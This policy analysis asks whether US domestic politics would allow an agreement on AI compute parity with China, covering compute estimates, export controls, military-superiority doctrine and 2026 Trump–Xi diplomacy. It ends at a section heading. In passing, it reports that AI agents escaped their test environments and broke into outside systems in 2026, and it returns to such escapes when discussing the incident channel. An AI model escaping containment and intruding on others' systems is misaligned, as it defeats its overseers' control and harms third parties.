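# Could the United States Agree to AI Compute Parity with China? The Domestic Politics

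## What compute parity would require of the United States

Compute is the processing power, mostly in specialised chips, that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The United States has several times as much of it as China. If the two governments ever agreed to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, they would have to decide how much compute each side may have, and the simplest rule is to treat both sides equally. Compute parity can mean equal limits on AI compute or equal holdings. These are very different, because two countries can be under the same limit while one owns nine times as much compute as the other.

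Calls to limit AI development grew in 2026, after AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all called for "pacing", or deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, concluded that the United States could safely do so because its real advantage over China is a compute lead of about 9 to 1. Pacing differs from parity because a country can slow its research and keep all its chips. But a Chinese negotiator would most want the United States to trade away the compute lead that makes pacing look safe to Americans.

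### Chips and export controls

An AI chip is a processor designed for the huge amount of arithmetic that modern AI models need. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), one costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand still exceeds supply. The chips at the centre of the dispute with China belong to two generations made by the American company Nvidia: Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, and its successor Blackwell, whose flagship is the B300.

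Analysts usually add up different chips in "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak operations per second at 8-bit precision by the same figure for the H100. The unit is convenient, but a treaty that relied on it would have a loophole. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) explains that the H100 and H200 contain the same logic die, but the H200 has more and better memory and so is better at running finished models. A count of peak operations would miss that difference. The two kinds of performance are also growing at different rates. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A government that agreed to a ceiling on one measure could therefore keep growing on the other.

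US export controls ban the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad or require a licence for it. Washington introduced the first controls aimed at AI chips in October 2022 (Chow 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). Nvidia's H100 and H200 exceed the rules' performance threshold almost tenfold. Nvidia designed a downgraded chip, the H20, to comply, but it later needed a licence too. Other rules cover the machines that make chips. The most advanced of these use extreme ultraviolet light, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* notes that only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, has managed to build them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), US and allied equipment controls have kept SMIC, China's main maker of advanced chips, on an older manufacturing process. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* interprets the controls as meant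 to limit China's AI rather than its semiconductor industry as such.

US limits on chip sales to China have changed over time. The Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell H200s to China but refused to allow sales of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. By December 2026, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026) described a new interim rule as part of an American escalation, with further bills pending in Congress. The compute ratio (US compute divided by Chinese compute) therefore depends partly on US licensing, and an administration can change it without negotiating with anyone.

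### How large the lead is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the firmest late-2026 estimate, which is that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Dan Wang uses the same ratio, roughly 7 to 1, in *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency. Epoch AI, a research institute, counts chips by the country where they end up. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so it can follow them through customs records and then add the chips China makes for itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the release, adds that China has a larger share of the world's AI chips, about 18%, than of compute because it relies on weaker chips. It also reports that the US share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, so the US lead is still widening.

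Parrack's 9 to 1 is a national total of the same kind. Its closest public source is Epoch's count, released two days earlier, which gives a lower ratio. Epoch's cumulative shares, 72% for the United States and 10% for China, give 7.2 to 1. The US share of new compute, 78%, gives 7.8 to 1 when set against 10% for China. The cumulative ratio would be 9 to 1 if China's share were 8% rather than 10%, and that difference is well within the error of any estimate of Chinese compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US lead at roughly ten times in May 2025. Nine to one is a reasonable round figure for worked examples, though seven to one has better support.

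Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever the machines were located. An American-owned data centre in the Gulf would count toward the US total if a treaty counted compute by owner, but not if it counted by location.

The American lead is much smaller when compute is counted by user. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Several American labs split the national total, and Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute is not held by the top labs.

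The gap looks smaller still by cruder measures. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts Chinese investment in AI at 15–20% of the American level, an American lead of between 5 and 7 to 1. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the electrical capacity of data centres of all kinds at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, or about 2.3 to 1. Because the gap depends so heavily on the measure, delegations would argue over which one to use before they argued over the limit.

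All estimates of Chinese compute are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) labels the Chinese series in its charts a lower bound, because it covers only verified systems in an opaque market. Smuggling is the largest unknown. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of all Chinese compute, within a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If a US-to-China ratio of 7 to 1 already includes the median, the ratio would be about 5 to 1 at the top of that range and about 9 to 1 at the bottom. The United States would therefore be giving up a lead whose size it doesn't know to within a factor of nearly two.

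The American lead in model quality is much smaller than the lead in compute. Wang puts American labs six to nine months ahead. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed 2026) puts the gap at up to nine months, and Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House select committee on China, put it at "several months or more". In July 2026, after new releases from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba, Chow reported that the gap had seemingly shrunk to weeks. Estimates of the model gap can change that much within half a year because labs can copy methods, steal model weights, or train on a rival's outputs, none of which would give them more chips.

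More compute allows faster research and wider use of AI. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times the compute does research perhaps 1.9 times as fast, because running more experiments in parallel brings diminishing returns. That is close to a square-root relationship, under which a 3 to 1 advantage in compute would make research about 1.7 times as fast. Deployment grows roughly in proportion to compute, so a country with nine times the compute can run about nine times as many AI workers of equal quality, in its economy or its armed forces. Americans who think the contest is about who has the best model in the near term will therefore find compute parity easier to accept than those who think it is about how many copies each side can run.

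### Five concessions

"Parity" has at least five meanings in public debate, each a different concession Washington might make. Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1, counting the chips located in each country.

Equal ceilings set the same maximum for both countries, which is parity in the strict legal sense. What they would require of the United States depends on how high the maximum is. A narrowed lead is an agreed compute ratio that still favours the United States but by less than today, for instance 3 to 1. In the table, "remove" means scrapping chips, shipping them to a third country or sealing them under inspection.

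| Terms | United States (has 9) | China (has 1) | Ratio on the first day | Ratio if both fill their limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceilings of 9 | Stops growing, removes nothing | May build 8 | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Equal ceilings of 5 | Removes 4 | May build 4 | 5 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Equal ceilings of 1 | Removes 8 | Stops growing, removes nothing | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 3 to 1, as ceilings of 9 and 3 | Stops growing, removes nothing | May build 2 | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
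| 3 to 1, as ceilings of 3 and 1 | Removes 6 | Stops growing, removes nothing | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

Even a ceiling that let the United States keep every existing chip would require it to give up substantial growth. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the US stock kept growing at the recent world rate of 2.6-fold a year, 9 units would become 23 after one year and 61 after two. With a ceiling of 9, the United States would forgo 14 units in the first year, and companies would lose the revenue they had expected from them.

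Yet equal ceilings of 9 would leave the American lead in place for some time, because China's own factories are far too small to fill its allowance. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Feith, in a piece for the Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents from Huawei, around 1–2% of the 6.89 million from the United States. On the generous assumption that a year of US production comes to the full 9 units, Huawei makes about 0.2 units a year and would need some forty years at that rate to build the missing 8. If it doubled its output every year, it would get there in the sixth year. CFR calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output.

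If China cannot reach the ceiling, the two countries have parity in law but not in fact. How long that lasts depends on two other terms, the agreement's duration and its treatment of export controls. A five-year agreement might expire before China caught up, but a fifteen-year one probably would not. If Beijing won the right to buy Nvidia chips up to its limit, the 8 units could arrive as fast as Nvidia and its suppliers could make them, and legal parity would become real within a few years. A president who proposed equal limits with the chip controls left in place would therefore be offering something very different from one who proposed equal limits without that condition.

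The 3-to-1 rows in the table are pairs of fixed ceilings, but negotiators could instead cap American holdings at three times what China actually has. The United States, with 9 units to China's 1, would then be in breach from the first day. It would have to remove 6 units or wait for China to build 2 more, and China could keep the American total down by not building.

The same problem affects a frozen ratio, which would keep the present compute ratio of 9 to 1. It looks the mildest of the five for Washington because neither side has to remove anything, but it would make American growth depend on Huawei's chip output. If China added 0.2 units in a year, the United States could add only 1.8, compared with 14 on the recent trend. A frozen ratio would also give Washington an odd incentive to allow chip exports, because every chip Nvidia sold to China would entitle American companies to install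 nine at home. Fixed ceilings of, say, 18 and 2 would avoid these problems but write a ninefold inequality into the text.

The two sides could also accept equal limits on research compute and leave the compute that serves customers unrestricted. Suppose each may devote half a unit to developing new models. China then has half a unit left for everything else and the United States has 8.5, so the American lead in deployed AI rises to 17 to 1. (Parrack reaches the same figure by supposing that the United States only matches Chinese research spending.) A government that fears runaway AI development more than Chinese competition would give up little by accepting these limits. They would be hard to verify, however, because the same chips can train a model one day and answer customers' questions the next. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates of leading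 developers' compute for research, training and inference (running finished models), but inspectors would need much firmer figures than an outside institute's estimates.

Finally, the lead can shrink without an agreement if Washington licenses more chip sales. One unit sold to China turns 9 to 1 into 9 to 2, or 4.5 to 1. If those chips would otherwise have gone to American buyers, which is likely while demand exceeds supply, the result is 8 to 2, or 4 to 1. The H200 decision was one such step. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judged that it helps Chinese firms make up for their shortage of compute for training frontier models in the short term. Selling Blackwell-class chips would shrink the lead further. IFP's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) estimated that the B30A is more than twelve times as powerful as the H20 and has half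 the B300's performance at half its price, so a buyer could match the B300 by ordering twice as many. China commits to nothing in return for such sales except payment, and Washington cannot recall the chips later.

### Why approval at home shapes the bargain

Which of these concessions a president could make depends on legislators, agencies, companies and voters at home. In the standard account, which the political scientist Robert Putnam set out in 1988 as a "two-level game", a leader bargains both with the foreign government and with the domestic groups whose approval the deal needs. Putnam called the set of international deals that would win that approval the "win-set". An agreement is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap. A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the Senate would reject further concessions, since a treaty needs the votes of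 two-thirds of the senators present. If the win-set is too small, no deal is possible, or the leader signs one and then fails to get it approved. A counterpart who expects that failure will offer less from the start. Equal ceilings of 1, which would mean switching off eight-ninths of American compute, are hard to place in any American win-set. Freezing the ratio at 9 to 1 would be far easier to approve in Washington, but China will probably refuse permanent second place. Whether anything in between could pass depends heavily on how firmly American institutions hold that the United States must stay ahead.

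## The doctrine of military superiority and AI leadership as a vital interest

The belief that the United States must stay ahead is much older than AI. Since the 1950s American defence planners have expected to face larger enemy forces and have relied on better technology to make up the difference, an approach they call an offset strategy. *Can America Maintain Its Military-Technology Edge?* (2014), from the Washington think tank CNAS (Center for a New American Security), defines an offset as a strategy that lets one force "overcome or mitigate another force's advantages". Planners want qualitative superiority, meaning better weapons and technology than the rival has. Officials now apply much the same standard to AI, and they would judge an agreement on compute by it.

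### Three offset strategies

After the Korean War, President Dwight Eisenhower adopted the first offset, which relied on American nuclear superiority to counter the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces. According to the Hoover Institution, he understood that the United States could not afford to match those forces. In CNAS's account, the strategy worked until the Soviet Union had a nuclear force that could survive an attack and strike back. After that, few could believe that Washington would answer an invasion of Western Europe with nuclear weapons, since doing so would have invited America's own destruction. The Navalist, a sceptical commentary, says the first offset was useful in practice for only about seven years.

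In the late 1970s Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, and William Perry, his under-secretary, looked for a military advantage that did not depend on nuclear weapons. Their strategy, the second offset, relied on electronics: surveillance sensors, satellite navigation, precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and the networks that connected them. These let a smaller force find and hit more targets. Deep into the 1980s, according to The Navalist, thoughtful officers still expected NATO to lose a war with the Warsaw Pact unless it resorted to nuclear weapons. The new weapons worked well in their first large war, the Gulf War of 1991, but that came more than a decade after the second offset began.

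The Pentagon announced a third offset in November 2014. CNA, a defence research organisation, describes it as centred on AI, human-machine cooperation and autonomy. Its chief advocate was Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence. *Work Calls for Third Offset Strategy to Bolster Future of Warfighting* (Cronk, 2015) reported his warning that the American "margin of technological superiority" was eroding, particularly in guided munitions, and that conventional deterrence had weakened as a result. Whereas Eisenhower and Brown had been trying to make up for Soviet numbers, Work was trying to make up for Chinese and Russian advances in technology, according to the synopsis of a history of the programme listed by the bookseller Blackwell's.

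When the United States lost a lead, it usually looked for one in something else. Even after President Nixon settled for "sufficiency" in nuclear weapons, the Pentagon sought a new advantage in conventional ones. Perry saw limits to this approach. In remarks that Manea (2018) raised with Work in *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence*, Perry called containment, deterrence and offset parts of a "holding strategy" because they did not change the geopolitical conditions.

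Compute fits this tradition awkwardly. In the Cold War, the United States relied on better technology to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces. In AI, the United States has about seven times China's compute, but its lead in model quality is months at most. China now has to make up for having less compute with cleverer engineering. The offsets are a good precedent for wanting the best chips and models, but a weaker one for insisting on having the most compute.

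### From two generations ahead to dominance

As vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, Work carried the argument into AI policy. The commission's 2021 *Final Report* warned that America's technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. It recommended that the United States stay "at least two generations ahead of China" in advanced microelectronics. This target specified the size of the lead in terms of chip quality, so anyone could in principle check whether the country still had it.

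The Biden administration abandoned that kind of standard eighteen months later. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech to a technology summit in September, Sullivan described the earlier approach to export controls as a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said this no longer suited the strategic environment, and that for foundational technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips" the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The administration introduced its first controls on AI chips the following month.

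This changed how large a lead counts as enough. A government that wants to be two generations ahead can bargain over anything beyond that margin, but one that wants the largest possible lead can't bargain away any of it, because a 9 to 1 advantage is always better than 3 to 1. Sullivan's is the hardest of the official statements to reconcile with parity, partly because he was talking specifically about chips, the hardware a compute agreement would limit.

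President Biden's next major statement called for both an American lead in AI and international rules. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued that October, he directed that "to retain its lead in AI" the country must keep developing the most sophisticated AI chips and building the most advanced computing infrastructure. He warned that "ceding the United States' technological edge" would greatly harm national security. The memorandum also made a stable framework for international AI governance one of its three objectives. Biden saw no conflict between the two goals, since he expected the United States to shape the rules while holding the lead. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan later summed up the administration's China policy as "compete like hell" while managing the competition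 intensively enough to avoid conflict.

Under President Trump the word became "dominance". In his foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump called it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, said in a White House release (2025) that winning the AI race was "non-negotiable". Rubio also wanted the world to keep running on American technology, which is as much a commercial goal as a military one. The official website for *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* similarly predicts that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards. If dominance means market share, selling Nvidia chips to China increases it, even though each sale reduces the American lead in compute.

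That autumn's general strategy, the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), was more restrained about American power as a whole. It criticised foreign policy elites for having sought "permanent American domination of the entire world". But it still called for the world's most "technologically advanced military", so the administration evidently rejected global domination without giving up the goal of a military lead.

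Military officials returned to the goal of dominance in January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the Department of War (2026) to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance". He described military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not reliably do what people intend. The reasoning behind a pacing agreement is close to the opposite. Hegseth did set a goal of "AI model parity", but he meant that soldiers should have models as current as those available to the public.

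In June, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" and technical "overmatch", military jargon for a margin so large that the enemy cannot compete. For the government's own use, Trump asked only for a plan to give security agencies "adequate access" to advanced computing, a standard of sufficiency based on what the agencies need rather than how the country compares with China.

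The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), released in August, is the most recent strategy and has the mildest wording. It seeks "clear technological superiority" undersea and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in military AI and autonomy. The difference may reflect how fast AI changes or how close China is. It may also mean nothing, because the same strategy says that the American military should remain the most technologically advanced in the world. Even a competitive advantage is a lead. Since 2021 officials have alternated between seeking a lead and seeking dominance, and none of these statements accepts merely sufficient capability for the country as a whole.

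### Does compute become military power?

The case against parity starts from the claim that chips in commercial data centres are also military assets. Hegseth put AI computing first in his list of America's "core asymmetric advantages". The armed forces depend heavily on models that private companies train, and he wants the latest ones in service within 30 days of public release. A country with more compute can train better models sooner and run more copies of them. In a war it could also switch commercial chips to military planning, intelligence or cyber operations.

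This argument is weak because the American military cannot yet use the AI it has. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence said the shortage of digital talent was the greatest obstacle to being ready for AI by 2025. In 2026 Trump was still ordering agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Hegseth himself called adoption rates "decisive variables". If slow contracting and old networks are holding the Pentagon back, more compute elsewhere in the country will not help it much. Suppose the armed forces use 5% of America's 9 units of compute, or 0.45 units. Under an equal ceiling of 5 units, they could keep all of it, and the cut would fall on companies and their customers.

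Opponents of parity can fairly reply that China may be better at turning compute into military power. In an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan argued that China has no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms, so civilian breakthroughs flow directly into its security forces. Suppose China's forces use 20% of its one unit of compute, or 0.2 units, and America's use 5% of its nine, or 0.45. American forces are ahead by more than 2 to 1, but only because their country has more compute overall. If both countries then filled equal ceilings of 5 units and kept the same shares, China's forces would have 1 unit and America's 0.25.

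Washington could respond by giving its forces a larger share of the country's compute, and in a crisis it surely would. But the White House strategy of August 2026 acknowledges that the private sector has critical capabilities the government lacks. Taking over commercial data centres during a war would require contracts, security clearances and software prepared beforehand. Compute and military power are therefore linked, but loosely. Compute matters more in a long war, when a country has time to convert its civilian machines, than in a short one, which its forces fight with whatever they have already installed.

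### Does a lead deter?

Work argued for the third offset on the ground that an enemy who expects to lose will not attack. The Cold War supports this argument less than its admirers suppose. The Soviet Union did not invade Western Europe while the United States had nuclear superiority or after that superiority ended, even in the 1980s, when NATO's own officers expected to lose a conventional war. Something other than superiority therefore did much to keep the peace, most likely both sides' fear of nuclear war.

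A lead can also make war more likely. Duck of Minerva's *The Self Fulfilling Prophecy of High Tech War* (2015), a post on an international relations blog, argues that the first offset may have increased the danger of a nuclear confrontation, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis. The post concedes uncertainty about whether the offset contributed to the absence of direct fighting. With AI, a rival who expects to fall further behind every year also has a reason to act early, and Trump has publicly promised a decisive and enduring advantage. A Chinese leader who believed him might sabotage American data centres, or deploy Chinese systems before making them safe.

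The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence saw part of this danger and warned that unchecked global use of AI weapons could cause unintended escalation and instability in a crisis. It recommended talks with competitors about crisis stability and a shared commitment that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. But it rejected a global ban on AI-enabled weapons as neither feasible nor in the American interest. Its members evidently thought Washington could reduce the dangers of the competition and still win it.

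Defenders of a lead can reply that nuclear parity was tolerable because each superpower could absorb an attack and still destroy the other, so a modest advantage in warheads was of little use. Equal compute offers no such assurance, because one country might discover a better algorithm, or cheat, and be well ahead before the other noticed. But under a compute agreement both countries would keep their nuclear weapons, and with them the deterrent that probably kept the peace before.

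The remaining danger is conventional war, above all over Taiwan. An American threat to use nuclear weapons there would be hard to believe, for the same reason it became hard to believe in Europe. The second offset was meant to solve that problem. If AI does give American forces an edge in such a war, giving it up could make China more tempted to attack Taiwan. This is the strongest argument that a lead deters, but it applies to fewer dangers than the phrase "any and all adversaries" suggests.

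### Could Washington regain a lost lead?

Many officials believe that a lead in AI, once lost, cannot be regained. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". If AI systems speed up AI research, the leading country may improve faster than the other can. Robert Work thought the American position was precarious even without this effect. In a 2021 remark reproduced by the consultancy WestExec, he said the country was "110 miles away" from going from two generations ahead to perhaps two behind. He was referring to the distance between China and Taiwan, which produces much of the world's advanced hardware.

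The history of the offsets suggests the opposite, since the United States lost its nuclear superiority and later built a new lead with precision weapons. Compute also goes out of date quickly. If the American stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, at least 62% of it is less than a year old at the end. A lead in compute therefore depends mainly on current chip production, and Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's.

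Suppose that both countries have filled equal ceilings of 5 units when the agreement lapses and, generously, that the United States can then add 9 units a year and China 0.2. After one year the United States would have 14 units to China's 5.2, a lead of 2.7 to 1. After two years it would have 23 to 5.4, or more than 4 to 1. On these assumptions, the agreement would not permanently end the US lead.

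This recovery assumes that the chip factories will still exist. Chipmakers build them because they expect sales, and under a low American ceiling the largest customers would buy only to replace old machines. After ten years, the industry might be a fraction of its present size, while China could have built up its own. Two years could also be far too long if AI is accelerating AI research. It took more than a decade to show that the second offset worked, against a rival whose technology was improving much more slowly than AI is now.

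However, first-mover advantages are a reason to avoid falling behind, and the United States would not be behind under parity. China would gain a first-mover advantage only if it secretly broke the agreement or was better prepared than the United States when it left. The fear of losing the lead for good is therefore largely reduced to two practical concerns that negotiators can do something about, which are whether inspections would detect cheating and which country could build faster if the agreement ended.

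### Why equality counts as a loss

A president who wanted to limit AI would compare an agreement on equal compute ceilings with a future in which neither country holds back. The official doctrine encourages comparing it instead with the present American lead, or with a dominance the country has yet to achieve. By that standard, equal ceilings are a loss however much safer they make both countries. Suppose an agreement halved the risk of a catastrophe for Americans and Chinese alike but cut the compute ratio from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1. An official who had to judge whether Americans were safer might well approve it, but one responsible for keeping the American advantage would object that it gave up two-thirds of that advantage.

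The loss would also be easier to see than the gain, because every idle or dismantled data centre would be in some member of Congress's district, while a disaster that was prevented would not be visible to anyone.

Military advice would add to the difficulty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, advise the president and testify to the Senate on whether American forces would prevail. Their services have spent years promising superiority. Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, introduced the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* by saying that carrying it out successfully was essential to maintaining "the air and space dominance our nation expects and deserves". An officer working to that standard could endorse equal ceilings only by showing that American forces would dominate without a lead in compute. Senators who opposed the agreement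 could quote the president's own words to the witnesses and ask whether the treaty met that standard, without needing a theory of AI risk. Opponents of SALT II similarly asked whether it conceded superiority to the Soviet Union.

How large an obstacle this is depends on which official phrase people take as the standard. On a plain reading, the phrases allow very different concessions:

| Standard | Frozen ratio of 9 to 1 | Narrowed lead of 3 to 1 | Equal ceilings that both sides fill |
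|---|---|---|---|
| "At least two generations ahead" (National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence) | Allowed if American chips stay that far ahead | Allowed on the same condition | Allowed on the same condition |
| "As large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan) | Ruled out, because the lead is still widening | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| "Unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance (White House, July 2025) | Probably allowed | Doubtful | Ruled out |
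| "Decisive and enduring" advantage (White House, June 2026) | Allowed | Arguable | Very hard to defend |
| "Competitive advantage" (White House, August 2026) | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable if the United States has better models or uses them better |

The commission's standard is the only one of the five that includes a number, and it would also most easily permit equal quantities of compute. The vagueness of the others gives a president some discretion. Nobody has said what ratio is decisive, so the White House could declare that 3 to 1 is, although it could not plausibly declare that 1 to 1 is.

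None of this legally binds a president. Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum after nineteen months with a single sentence in his own, and a successor could do the same to his. The administration also hasn't followed Sullivan's rule consistently, since it decided to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Its 2026 diplomacy is a further test of what it means by dominance. But a president who intended to accept a smaller lead would be wise to change the official standard before negotiations began. If the standard were still "decisive and enduring" when the agreement reached the Senate, the agreement's supporters would have to explain why the president had settled for less.

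## What the Trump administration has accepted and refused

President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. A fourth meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The two leaders have agreed to keep talking about the dangers of AI, but they have announced no limit on how much AI either country may build. The administration's trade policy has been more flexible than its speeches, since in the same year it licensed chip sales that could shrink the American lead.

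### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The May summit produced, at most, a framework for discussing AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit advertised deals for American workers, farmers and industry, and opened with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs expects this formula to guide relations for three years and beyond, which would outlast Trump's term. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the summit with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue, but a DigiChina forum of specialists hosted at Stanford, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, found uneven progress on science and technology. Washington was hostile to China at the time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed several recent American moves against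 China, including a memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

A plan emerged in July for official talks on AI, which Asia Times (2026) said would be the first under this administration. In September, American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations before Xi's visit (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

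The Washington summit on 24 September turned this into two commitments, which the White House announced in a second *Fact Sheet* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two countries established a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about SI incidents. "SI", short for super intelligence, is Trump's preferred name for AI, and both governments agreed to use it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Beijing also confirmed the incident channel, but that the summit as a whole produced no major breakthrough.

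The White House did not define an incident, and according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, nobody had explained what each side would have to tell the other. It was unclear, for example, whether an American lab would have to report it if its agents escaped a test and broke into a foreign company. Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". That comparison can support either optimism or pessimism about limits on AI. Washington and Moscow signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within two months of setting up their hotline in June 1963, but they took another nine years to limit strategic missiles.

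On 10 November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary and Trump's main negotiator with China on AI, said he expected the two governments to use the Dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). The arrangement carried no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

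It is unclear whether the Dialogue met by its deadline. Bessent had said that the leaders would advance it in Shenzhen, and they discussed AI there on 19 November, which could loosely count as keeping that promise. The state news agency Xinhua released Beijing's account of the meeting, which Guangming Online carried as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong 2026). In that account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence. The account does not mention a session of the Dialogue, and neither did Bessent in the remarks that Reuters reported from his television interview the next day.

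Bessent did announce something new in that interview, an understanding with China on military AI. He counted it among the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carried the Reuters report. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but at another point he referred only to "major" military actions and operations. The broader wording would require a person to take part whenever an AI system chose a target, whereas the narrower one might require only that a person order the campaign. Xinhua's account omits the understanding, although Xi's remark that AI must always remain under human control is consistent with it. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans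 in charge of military AI*.

Neither the September passage on AI nor the Chinese account of Shenzhen mentions compute, chips or limits on development. Both governments agreed only to things that don't reduce their capability. They can compare tests, warn each other of accidents and keep officers in charge of attacks while building as many data centres as they like. Bessent made the same point when he defended the military understanding as having "nothing to do with competition", which could not be said of a ceiling on compute.

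### Trump's refusals

Two days before he received Xi, Trump used his speech at the United Nations General Assembly, where AI had become a leading subject, to reject the idea of a global body to govern AI. According to Enikos' *Politico* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, his reasons were that the United States was ahead and that he would not stifle the technology.

Kratsios took the same position after the Washington summit, in a post that Stan quotes. He said the United States was committed to dialogue on superintelligence but that this "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

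Kratsios objected to handing authority to an international institution. A treaty under which the United States and China inspected each other would need no such institution, though he might well see foreign inspectors in American data centres as a form of foreign control. Trump had a separate objection, to slowing down while ahead. That objection applies to any compute ceiling low enough to slow the United States down, whoever enforces it.

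Trump has repeated his objection in several settings. In Ireland in September, he played down the need to slow AI development, as some American companies were then proposing. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he said, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Later that month, when he and Xi agreed on the alert system, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. He was therefore already treating domestic safety rules, which are far less demanding than a cap on compute, as a threat to the American lead.

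Bessent has given a more practical reason for staying ahead. After Shenzhen he told his interviewer that American labs had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use in cyberattacks. This argument leaves some room for negotiation because it concerns the quality of American models rather than the number of American chips, and it would be weaker if China could show that it was controlling those models. But defenders also need compute to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, so Bessent could reasonably oppose a low ceiling on compute for the same reason.

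None of these statements explicitly rules out a limit, because nobody had proposed one to the administration in public negotiations. They show how Trump would probably describe one.

### Selling chips while promising to win

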